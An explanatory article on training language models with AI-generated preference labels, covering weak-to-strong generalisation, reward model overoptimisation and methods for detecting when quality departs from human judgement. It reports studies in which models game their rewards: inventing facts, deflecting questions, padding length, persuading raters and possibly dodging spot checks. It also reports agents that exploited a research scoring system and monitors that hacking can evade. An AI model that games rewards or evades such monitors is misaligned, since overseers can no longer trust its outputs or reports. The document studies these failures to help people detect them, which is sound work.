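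The theory works only for qualities where more is always better. Formality and detail have a best amount, and Young shows that pushing such qualities in a single direction cannot improve every answer. In the email example, a teacher that always favours formality would help if the student wrote too casually but do harm once its tone was right. Many of the measured differences between AI judges and people involve qualities that have a best amount, including length and formatting.

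### Do students copy the teacher's mistakes?

A student that copied its teacher perfectly would repeat every mistake, but a capable student may learn what the labels have in common and ignore some of the errors. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels. They measured

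gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the comparison model 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, the largest students often recovered more than half. On the preference data behind ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%. With a ten-point gap, that would put the student only one point above its teacher. Preferences were therefore the hardest of these tasks to learn from flawed labels. (The students here were themselves reward models, and Burns and colleagues didn't use them to train a chatbot.)

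The students copied some of their teachers' errors. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, and when the teacher was much weaker, the student's accuracy on the preference data often rose and then fell during training. Larger students copied fewer errors. Rewarding students for sticking to their own confident predictions raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the size gap between student and teacher was largest. However, none of the methods worked consistently on every task.

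Burns and colleagues trained strong students on labels from weaker teachers. In practice, AI teachers are often stronger than their students, but the experiment still applies when a strong teacher misjudges what people want. Students generalised better when the teacher's errors were harder to imitate. A preference for long answers is very easy to imitate, so even a capable student will probably learn it.

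Students can also pick up traits that nobody would notice in the labels. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that judges with a built-in bias passed behavioural traits to neutral students through simple choices between two answers. In the main experiment, the researchers could read the judge's exact probabilities, which can carry a finer signal than choices made in text. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge's scores also transmit traits.

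Later studies of weak teachers are more encouraging, with some reservations. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) trained a 125-million-parameter model on some of the human labels in HH-RLHF and had it label the remaining pairs. Student models trained on its labels matched or beat those trained on the original human labels for the same pairs. Tao and Li also found cases where the small model was a better teacher than GPT-4 working from a prompt alone.

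The tiny model had learned its preferences from people, so AI preferences didn't replace human ones here. It may have learned what raters tended to agree on and dropped some of the noise in their individual choices, which is considerable in HH-RLHF. A gold reward model and GPT-4 judged the students, GPT-4 on only 100 prompts, so Tao and Li don't show that people would like the students equally.

Recovery on preference data can also be much higher than Burns and colleagues found. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to label pairs for an 8-billion-parameter one. On six preference datasets, the larger model recovered between 32% and 146% of the gap, although the gaps were only about two to five points.

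These gains carried over less well to other data. Across the Llama and Qwen models in the study, reward models trained on weak labels came within about one point of the ceiling on the dataset they had learned from. On other datasets meant to measure the same quality, such as helpfulness, they fell 6.4 points short on average. The weak labels accounted for only 1.2 points of that shortfall, and the rest remained when the same models were trained on the original labels. Le and colleagues cut the 1.2 points to 0.2 by penalising changes to the larger model's internal representations.

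AI agents have also found ways to recover more of the gap on preference data. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent a week improving methods for training a Qwen model on a smaller model's labels, and recovered 23% of the gap. Claude agents then worked for another five days and reached 97%. Anthropic found that the agents sometimes exploited the scoring in unexpected ways. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the improvement vanished in production.

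## What happens when a student is pushed further toward the teacher's preferences?

The comparisons of human and AI labels covered students after a fixed amount of training. A developer can push a student further by training it for longer or lowering the KL penalty, and the proxy reward will usually keep rising. Human ratings of the answers tend to rise with it for a while, but may then level off or fall. The point where they stop rising is called the point of departure, and raising the proxy reward beyond it is called overoptimisation.

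### Why does selection find the proxy's errors?

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example in which a model has three possible answers to a prompt and the proxy overrates the rarest one.

| Answer | Share of the starting model's answers | Chance of being acceptable | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.60 | 0.48 |
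| C | 2% | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The proxy reward is 60% acceptability and 40% some irrelevant feature, perhaps a confident tone, that is strongest in C. This proxy would look good in an ordinary check. If a developer drew pairs of different answers from the starting model, the proxy would pick the better one 92% of the time, because C rarely appears.

Gans shows that a student pushed far enough toward the teacher's preferences gives only answer C, and so does worse than the starting model. The formula for the optimal student also gives how the student behaves between these two points.

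| β | Student answers C | Average proxy reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first the student mostly replaces B with A, which the proxy correctly scores much higher (by 0.14). Once B has almost gone, the student can gain more reward only by replacing A with C, which the proxy wrongly scores 0.02 higher. The proxy hasn't got any worse during training, but the remaining gains in reward come from its error.

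Best-of-n selection has the same problem. With four draws, there is an 8% chance that at least one is C, and average acceptability is 0.844. With 100 draws, the chance is 87%, and average acceptability drops to 0.466. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

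### How far can a student go before quality falls?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how students' scores changed as they were pushed further toward a teacher's preferences. Doing this with people would have taken an enormous number of labels, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human raters. The experiment treated this model's score, called the gold reward, as the truth. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised GPT-3 students against the smaller models and tracked the gold reward.

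They describe the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the student and its starting model. The gain in gold reward is

- **Best-of-n:** d × (α − β × d)
- **Reinforcement learning:** d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α and β are fitted to the data separately for each method, and this β isn't the KL penalty. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it.

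For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of draws. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain is d − 0.2d², which peaks at d = 2.5. The KL divergence at that point is d² = 6.25 nats. Since (n − 1)/n is almost 1 for large n, ln n must be about 7.25, which gives roughly 1,400 draws.

| Draws | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
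| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

In this example, the first 16 draws bring 79% of the possible gain, and going far past the peak loses little of it. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion draws. A developer who uses best-of-n with a few dozen draws and a proxy like this one therefore faces little risk from overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

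The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, so the peak is very sensitive to the quality of the proxy. With α = 1, the peak is at 20 nats when β = 0.4 and at 41 nats when β = 0.35. Reinforcement learning also needs much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a developer can't infer a safe number of nats for one method from the other.

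Larger reward models and more labels gave better results, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the number of labels, so a developer can't use their curves to decide how many to buy. A larger student gained less from training, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance. The KL penalty did no better than stopping early, because gold reward depended only on how far the student had moved. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

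Refitting the reward model to fresh labels should delay the decline. If each of k rounds restarts the curve and covers an equal share of the distance d, the final gain under the formula increases by β × d × ln k. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it, and they expect it to fail when the rounds are very short.

### What did the gold reward leave out?

The study used a gold reward model as its ground truth, and that model also made mistakes. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten draws, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. With 100 draws, it picked a description of a tornado, which had a gold reward of −0.34. With 30,000 draws, it picked an answer about potholes, which had a gold reward of 0.55, higher than the sponge's, though most people would surely prefer the sponge.

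Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, which is the main worry with an AI teacher. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the target of training on AI labels as a compressed version of another model's approximation of human values. Errors can enter both when the reward model copies the teacher and when the teacher copies people, and Gao and colleagues' curves measure only the first kind. Human ratings can therefore start to fall while the teacher's ratings are still rising. In the earlier example of a mild disagreement, human ratings fell from the start even though the reward model copied the teacher perfectly.

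### Have human raters seen quality fall?

There is less evidence from people, and it is older. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) fitted a reward model to human comparisons of summaries, then optimised students against it to different degrees. As optimisation increased, people liked the summaries more at first, then less. Under the strongest optimisation, the reward model's predictions were inversely related to people's preferences. The test used an early version of the reward model, and a better one could presumably have withstood more optimisation before the summaries got worse.

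In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan and colleagues, 2024), a language model wrote essays under one prompt and judged them under another. It repeatedly revised each essay in response to its own feedback. People scored the essays by the same criteria, and the model's scores increasingly diverged from theirs. Nobody trained the model during this process, so repeated feedback from a flawed judge can be enough to cause the divergence.

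Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that leave out the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied such methods, including direct preference optimisation, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of human judgement. The reinforcement learning formula fitted those verdicts well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. Correcting for length during training didn't stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

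### When does quality fall, level off or keep rising?

Some errors in the proxy do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount. This proxy still ranks the answers correctly, so using it to select answers can't lower quality. The optimal student doesn't change either, because the constant multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor.

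Random errors slow progress without reversing it. Suppose that quality and the proxy's errors are independent and both follow a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average, this much extra quality:

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of errors)

If true quality and the proxy's error have equal variance, half of every apparent gain is real, however hard the developer pushes. Quality can fall only if the errors are worse among the answers that the proxy scores highest. Length is a likely example. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model will keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping.

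Khalaf and colleagues describe four shapes that the curve can take. Whether it rises or falls at first depends largely on whether the starting model's ordinary answers with higher proxy rewards also tend to be better, and its final direction depends largely on the few answers with the highest proxy rewards.

| Across ordinary answers, a higher proxy reward means | Among the top-scoring answers, it means | As selection gets stronger, quality |
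|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | Keeps rising |
| Better | Worse | Rises, then falls |
| Worse | Better | Falls, then rises |
| Worse | Worse | Falls from the start |

If the top-scoring answers are all about equally good, quality levels off, because the student only moves between answers of the same standard.

An example from Wahi shows that the effect of stronger training depends on which answers the proxy overrates. A model has five possible answers, and their average quality is 0.31 before training. One proxy overrates two rare, poor answers. As training against it gets stronger, average quality rises to 0.67 and then drops to 0.40. Another proxy overrates the most common answer, which is worthless, and average quality falls from the start. The answers and their true quality are the same in both cases.

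Distance from the starting model is therefore a poor measure of damage. In another of Wahi's examples, the proxy overrates one student by 0.40 after a move of 0.013 nats and another by only 0.15 after a move of 0.28 nats.

Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that the curve can turn at most once for any bounded measure of quality. This seems too strong. Suppose a proxy ranks a model's answers in this order, from lowest to highest: 90% are mediocre (quality 0.5), 9% are excellent (1), 0.9% are worthless (0) and 0.1% are excellent (1). Average quality rises from 0.54 with one draw to 0.78 with 20, falls to 0.31 with 300, then rises to almost 1 with 10,000. The theorem holds when quality has a single peak along the proxy's ranking, which may be common, but a developer can't assume it.

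### Does quality still collapse in newer experiments?

Quality levelled off in the most thorough recent experiment, reported in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses "rent", an economics term for income gained without producing anything of value, to mean proxy reward that the gold reward doesn't support.

The researchers used small open models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The gold reward was the average score of two larger reward models, which labelled about 111,500 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models from each family on these pairs. For the main experiment, they chose a Qwen and a Llama reward model that were equally accurate, each matching the gold reward on about 80% of new pairs. They then trained Qwen and Llama students against each reward model for 600 steps.

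Their main measure is

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward / gain in proxy reward)

with both gains in standard deviations. If the proxy reward rises by 2 and the gold reward by 1.2, the index is 0.4, so 40% of the apparent progress has no support. An index of 0 means that all the progress is real, and an index above 1 means that quality has fallen.

By the end of training, the index was between 0.41 and 0.66. In one Qwen run, it was 0.07 after 50 steps. The gold reward in that run peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the proxy reward kept rising, which raised the index to 0.39. In every main run, the gold reward ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

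Part of the index probably reflects ordinary error. The reward models' scores correlated at about 0.71 with the gold reward. If their errors were pure noise, each standard deviation of proxy reward would bring about 0.71 standard deviations of gold reward, for an index of 0.29. The index for a Qwen student, 0.41, is not far above that, but the index for a Llama student is 0.66. The researchers think the Llama figure is higher simply because the weaker Llama starting model could achieve less real improvement.

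Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. They found smaller drops with stronger penalties and a drop of 0.067 with a weaker one. But they tried each of these settings only once or in exploratory runs, and 0.067 is within the range of the main results. The students had also moved a long way, between 112 and 261 nats. It isn't clear whether the quality of their answers would have fallen with more training.

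A plateau is less alarming to a developer than a collapse, but it is harder to notice because the student can pick up bad habits while its average quality still looks fine.

### What do students learn to exploit?

The researchers asked the students about each of 300 things that don't exist, such as the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014", and asked them 300 ordinary factual questions.

| Student | Reward model | Capture index | Invented details about things that don't exist | Left ordinary questions unanswered |
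|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | Before training | | 95% | 21% |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 100% | 10% |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 30% | 98% |

The two reward models were trained on labels from the same source and were equally accurate, but the students trained against them behaved in opposite ways. Students trained against the Qwen reward model made things up almost every time, while those trained against the Llama reward model mostly avoided answering, typically by explaining how to look the answer up. The reward models' 80% agreement rate did not indicate either habit. The Llama student trained against the Llama reward model answered only 2% of the ordinary questions correctly, compared with 35% before training.

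The scores explain most of this. Before training, the Qwen reward model scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above an honest admission of uncertainty, while the gold reward scored them about one standard deviation below. The Llama reward model did not score a Qwen student's invented details above an honest admission. It scored the Llama student's invented details 0.56 above, yet that student learned to deflect, perhaps because deflecting scored even higher.

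Sycophancy hardly changed. Both reward models gave about the same score whether or not an answer adopted the user's wrong suggestion, so training did not push the students toward or away from doing so. Wang and colleagues conclude that training will amplify a fault the reward model scores highly but leave in place one that doesn't affect the score. They suspect that sycophancy would grow if a reward model gave higher scores for agreement.

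Some of the unsupported reward was also linked to formatting and length. When the researchers stripped the formatting from the answers of the Qwen student trained against the Qwen reward model, 35% of its unsupported reward disappeared. Under the Llama reward model, formatting accounted for at most 4%. Answers grew from about 220 tokens to between 308 and 847, depending on the pair of models, and length was associated with 14% to 30% of the unsupported reward. Formatting also increased in larger public models. In Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, it became 15 to 24 percentage points more common during preference training, then stayed level when training moved on to answers that a program could check.

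### Is a related reward model easier to exploit?

Reward models overrated answers from their own family by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations more than unrelated reward models did. Most of this extra overrating was present before any selection, and it didn't make the reward models easier to exploit. With best-of-n, the capture index for related and unrelated pairs never differed by more than 2.7 percentage points. With reinforcement learning, the difference at 4 nats was 0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.10.

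This makes sense if the family premium acts like a constant error added to every answer the student gives. The result is reassuring about using a related reward model, but all the reward models here were trained on equal shares of answers from the three families. One trained only on its own family's answers might do worse.

The number of labels mattered much more than family. With 64 draws, the average capture index was 0.42 for reward models trained on 5,000 pairs, 0.25 for those trained on 20,000 and 0.17 for those trained on 80,000.

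### Do spot checks help?

Wang and colleagues also tried checking a random share of the student's answers during training. A checked answer lost its proxy reward and received

gold reward − F × (overrating beyond a tolerance)

where the overrating is the proxy reward minus the gold reward, and F sets the size of the fine. The researchers kept the share of answers checked times F equal to 1, so rare checks came with large fines and frequent checks with small ones. Suppose an answer has a proxy reward of 2 and a gold reward of 0.5, and the tolerance is 0.5. It is then overrated by 1 beyond the tolerance. If the researchers check 20% of answers, F is 5 and a checked answer scores −4.5. If they check 2%, F is 50 and it scores −49.5.

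Since the gold reward was now part of training, two Gemma 4 models judged the results by comparing each student with its starting model.

| Method | Student's win rate over the starting model |
|---|---|
| No checks | 66.6% |
| 2% of answers checked, F = 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% checked, F = 20 | 70.9% |
| 20% checked, F = 5 | 71.4% |
| 5% checked, no fine | 68.0% |
| Suspicious answers checked (8% in practice), F = 20 | 73.1% |
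| Gold reward for every answer | 75.7% |
| Penalty for length | 60.4% |
| Lower of two reward models' scores | 61.4% |

Frequent, mild checks worked better than rare, severe ones. The win rate rose by 3.9 points for each tenfold increase in the share checked, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 6.5. A likely reason is that a few huge penalties dominate the training updates.

The targeted checks covered answers that the student's own reward model scored much higher than an unrelated reward model did. They had the best result of the partial checks, but they covered more answers than planned and did no better per check than random checks. There was a faint sign that the student had learned to keep its answers just below the threshold for a check. About 3.7% more answers than expected fell there, compared with 0.1% under random checks, but the difference could be due to chance.

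Whether combining two reward models gives a poor result depends on which model evaluates the students. The Gemma judges preferred students trained without checks to students trained this way, but the gold reward rated the latter higher, at 1.78 against 1.67. Their answers were very long, averaging 728 tokens, and the judges may have penalized that length. No people compared any of these answers, so we can't say which rating is closer to human judgement.

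In practice a developer has no gold reward, so people would have to check the answers. A run of this size produces about 307,000, and checking 5% of them means scoring about 15,400. At a dollar or more per judgement, that would cost at least $15,000 for one run of a very small model.

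## How can the point of departure from human judgement be detected?

The direct way to find the point of departure is to have people judge the student at several stages of training. A developer can do this in five steps:

1. Set aside prompts that resemble users' requests and keep them out of training.
2. Save a copy of the student, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals, and have each checkpoint and the starting model answer the prompts.
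3. Show people each checkpoint's answer next to the starting model's, in random order and without saying which is which, and ask which is better.
4. Have the teacher compare the same pairs.
5. Plot the two win rates side by side and look for the first checkpoint where the teacher's rises and people's doesn't.

An invented run might look like this.

| Training steps | Teacher prefers the checkpoint | People prefer the checkpoint |
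|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58% | 55% |
| 200 | 66% | 60% |
| 300 | 73% | 60% |
| 400 | 79% | 57% |

The point of departure lies between steps 200 and 300, so the developer would keep the checkpoint from step 200. Plotting the reward model's score as a third curve helps identify the cause. If that score keeps rising after the win rate judged by the teacher has stopped, the student is exploiting the reward model's errors in copying the teacher, and more AI labels could correct them cheaply. In this run, the win rate judged by the teacher rises too, so the teacher's preferences differ from people's, and more of its labels won't help.

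### How many comparisons does this take?

Win rates from small samples are too noisy for this purpose. To tell a win rate p₁ from a win rate p₂, each checkpoint needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

comparisons. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is really there. For 60% and 55%, that comes to 7.84 × 0.4875 / 0.0025, or about 1,530 comparisons per checkpoint. A difference half as large would take about four times as many.

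Using the same prompts for every checkpoint reduces the number needed, because some prompts are easy or hard for the starting model regardless of which checkpoint it is compared with. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends this kind of item-by-item comparison for coding agents. If the verdicts on two checkpoints correlate at ρ across prompts, the number needed is multiplied by about 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.5, 765 prompts are enough.

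Comparing the checkpoints directly with each other further reduces the number of comparisons needed. If one checkpoint beats the starting model 60% of the time and another beats it 55% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the first should beat the second in about 55% of direct comparisons. Telling 55% from an even split takes only about 750 comparisons in total.

| Design | Comparisons for two checkpoints | Comparisons for eight checkpoints |
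|---|---|---|
| Different prompts for each checkpoint | 3,060 | 12,240 |
| Same prompts, ρ = 0.5 | 1,530 | 6,120 |
| Each checkpoint against an earlier one | 750 | 5,250 |

These savings are limited if different people judge the two checkpoints, because ρ then can't be much higher than the agreement between raters after correcting for chance. With raters who agree only 56% of the time, as in one test on HH-RLHF, using the same prompts would save about 12%. Direct comparisons can also miss a slow decline, since neighbouring checkpoints may differ by only a point or two. Comparing each new checkpoint with the best one so far partly solves this.

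Treating the absence of a rise as a sign of departure also produces false alarms. At 80% power, a test misses one in five real five-point rises, and each miss looks like a departure. Waiting for several bad readings in a row makes them less likely. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a rule that ends training after a set number of consecutive falls in an outside evaluation and keeps the best checkpoint. In a simulation, it stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs early. But only falls trigger the rule, and in the most thorough recent experiment quality levelled off instead. On a plateau, where readings differ only by chance, any four have a 1 in 24 chance of being in falling order, so the rule could let training continue for a long time.

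Few developers will pay for thousands of comparisons in every run. Cheaper signals can't replace them, but they can show when to buy them.

### Does the proxy still track human scores?

A developer can ask people to score a small sample of the student's current answers at each checkpoint and correlate those scores with the proxy reward. With 200 answers, a measured correlation of 0.70 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.76, which is precise enough to reveal a large drop. The answers need to be new because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a reward model that is accurate on the original data may not be accurate on the student's current answers.

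*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to the starting model. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on that model's behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than at the start. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times as long as cars drive normally. A system trained to raise average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast but left other cars stuck. The correlation broke down in all five settings tested. One was RLHF, where the true reward fell from 16.4 to 9.2 in training without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The "true" reward there was a larger reward model, so the result doesn't show what people would have thought of the answers.

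They also prove a lower bound on the real improvement:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations, and r is the correlation on the starting model's answers. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is another measure of how far the student has moved from the starting model. It equals the average, over the student's answers, of the ratio of the student's probability for an answer to the starting model's, minus one. Suppose r is 0.7, the proxy has risen by 1.8 and χ² is 4. The true reward must then have risen by at least 0.53. If further training brings the proxy gain to 2.0 and χ² to 9, the bound drops to −0.20 and no longer guarantees that the true reward has risen.

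The advantage is that people only have to score the starting model's answers. But χ² is always at least exp(KL) − 1. At a KL of 10 nats, the proxy would have to rise by more than 100 standard deviations before the bound became positive, so the bound is useful only very early in training. Even a positive bound shows only that the student is better than it was at the start, and its quality could already be falling from a peak.

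A falling correlation can also be a false alarm. Suppose the proxy is half quality and half random error, so that its correlation with quality is 0.71. If training halves the spread of proxy scores by removing the low ones, the correlation drops to 0.45, even though half of every gain in proxy score is still a gain in quality. The correlation can also fail to reveal a real problem, because it doesn't change if every answer gains the same useless padding and the same extra reward. The developer should therefore also check whether average human scores are rising, as the capture index does with a gold reward.

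### Do several reward models start to disagree?

A developer can look for the departure by measuring disagreement among reward models, which needs no human labels once those models are trained. The developer trains several on the same preferences with different random seeds, uses one or all of them to train the student, and checks whether their scores for the student's answers diverge as training continues.

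Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models of each size for each task. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. During reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, they sampled five answers per prompt every 2,000 steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty. Reward models agreed less when their underlying language models came from separate training runs than when they shared one, so an ensemble built from a single base model gives a weaker warning of departure from human judgement.

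Disagreement between reward models gives no warning when they all make the same mistake. On the helpful conversation task, the share of answers containing lists rose to about 50% when the student trained against the whole ensemble, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Every reward model in the ensemble scored these changes highly. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction when answers are far from anything in their training data.

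Reward models fitted to one AI teacher's labels all learn its biases, so they can agree perfectly about a formal answer that people dislike. Disagreement between them detects errors in copying the teacher but is little help in finding the teacher's own errors, which is a serious limitation when the teacher is an AI.

A judge that had no part in training can detect some of these departures. In the same study, a large reward model fitted to the same preference data rated the students fairly favourably. A PaLM 2 judge that hadn't seen the data found more cases where the win rate fell as the student moved further from its starting model. For an AI teacher, the equivalent is a judge from another model family. It costs little to run on every checkpoint, but judges from different companies share many errors, so a good score from it is weaker evidence than a bad one. Once a developer uses it to choose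 checkpoints or settings, the student is being selected for that judge's scores too.

### Is a small KL divergence safe?

Stopping training at a fixed number of nats of KL divergence takes almost no extra work, because training already measures the divergence and nobody has to judge the answers. The right limit depends partly on the preference labels, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* examines how much divergence a given set of them can support. But quality can fall even when the divergence is still very small.

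In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward was based on citations, legal jargon and length, and did not depend on whether the answer was right. They tested three checkpoints from early in training on 84 held-out questions.

| Step | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
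| 30 | 0.00198 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
| 45 | 0.00725 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

Accuracy fell by 17 points while the KL divergence stayed below 0.01, but the paper doesn't say whether the divergence is per answer or per token. The figures are probably averages per token, which is how training software often reports them. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any outcome can differ between two models by at most √(KL/2), so figures for whole answers would allow a fall of only about 8 points between the first and last checkpoints. For answers of 136 tokens, the average length near the start, 0.00725 per token comes to about 1 nat per answer, which would make the failure of the KL limit less dramatic than it looks.

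The student had apparently already got worse after a move of one nat, which is still small. The evidence is thin, though, since the drop is 14 questions in a single training run. Accuracy also isn't the same as human preference, and some readers might have liked the longer answers with more citations.

By the end, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had dropped from 0.500 to 0.072, mainly because the share of responses with a final "yes" or "no" had fallen from 90% to 11%. The reward was higher for longer responses, so they grew until they reached a 256-token limit, which probably cut off many of the conclusions. Anyone who read a few of these responses would have noticed the missing answers, which the KL divergence did not reveal.

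Limiting χ² instead would give more weight to rare answers that become much more common. Suppose the student gives an answer 1% of the time that the starting model gave once in a million. This adds 0.09 nats to the KL divergence but 100 to χ². In the RLHF experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, the best χ² penalty reached a true reward of 16.94 and the best KL penalty reached 16.81. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty.

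### Do hacked answers look different inside the model?

A model represents an answer internally as numbers called activations. If exploiting the reward produces unusual activations, a monitor might detect the exploitation before the text looks wrong.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, sorted a student's answers to 100 prompts by hand into normal answers and exploitative ones, which took advantage of flaws in the reward model. They compared activations from the last layer of the model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Average similarity was 0.75 among normal answers, 0.67 among exploitative ones and 0.45 between the two groups. The groups clearly differ, but the researchers had already labelled the answers and didn't test whether activations could reveal the point of departure in a new run. The difference may also come from obvious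 features of the text. In one of their examples, the reward model had learned to favour apologies and the student apologised constantly, which a word count would catch.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a usable alarm. It trains a reward model that compresses each answer into a small representation meant to keep only what matters for preferences. It then measures how far each of the student's answers lies from the starting model's answers, taking into account how those answers are spread. An answer counts as an outlier if a distance that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. A developer can track the share of outliers and stop training when it climbs. Hacked answers stood out across four language models and 15 datasets, but GPT-4 had labelled them as hacked by looking for known patterns, so the method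 could miss the same kinds of hacking that GPT-4 misses. Hacked answers also didn't stand out this way in standard reward models. Finally, an outlier isn't necessarily hacked, since a student that learned to give much better answers than its starting model might set off the same alarm.

Other monitors are trained on examples of hacking. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, trained classifiers on the activations of a normal model and of one fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking. They then applied the classifiers to models trained on mixtures of normal and hacking examples. The classifiers had F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.95 on these models, measured against GPT-4o's verdicts. F1 combines the share of hacked answers caught with the share of alarms that are correct. These models had learned to hack by imitating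 examples, and a model that discovers a new way to hack its reward during training may have quite different activations.

### What can simple counts reveal?

The easiest signals to track are average length, the share of answers with lists or headings, and the rate of agreement with false claims. A developer can compare the first two with the answers that people preferred in the original data. In the summarising experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, but the trained student's summaries were far longer than either. A gap like this is a good reason to ask people whether they still like the extra length. Measuring agreement requires a fixed set of prompts that contain mistakes, like the sycophancy tests OpenAI lacked when it released its GPT-4o update.

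These counts only cover habits that someone has thought of. In the experiment with two equally accurate reward models, one led students to invent facts and the other led them to avoid answering, and the developer could not have told which had happened from length or formatting.

A count of a feature also becomes less informative when the reward depends on that feature. Sahoo and Shenk designed a score for how lawyerly an answer looks, but it mostly measured length. The score rose at each of the three early checkpoints as accuracy fell, so it was a reasonable warning at first. By the end, nearly every answer scored close to the maximum, and the score could no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a monitor should be independent of the reward it monitors.

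### What if the student has learned to persuade people?

All of these signals are supposed to lead back to human comparisons, but those comparisons can also fail. Students trained on human approval can get better at convincing raters without getting better at the task. Suppose half of a student's answers are wrong, both before and after training, and raters come to approve 20 percentage points more of the wrong ones. Overall approval then rises by 10 points. On the developer's plot, the student's win rate as judged by people climbs along with its win rate as judged by the teacher, so there seems to be no departure.

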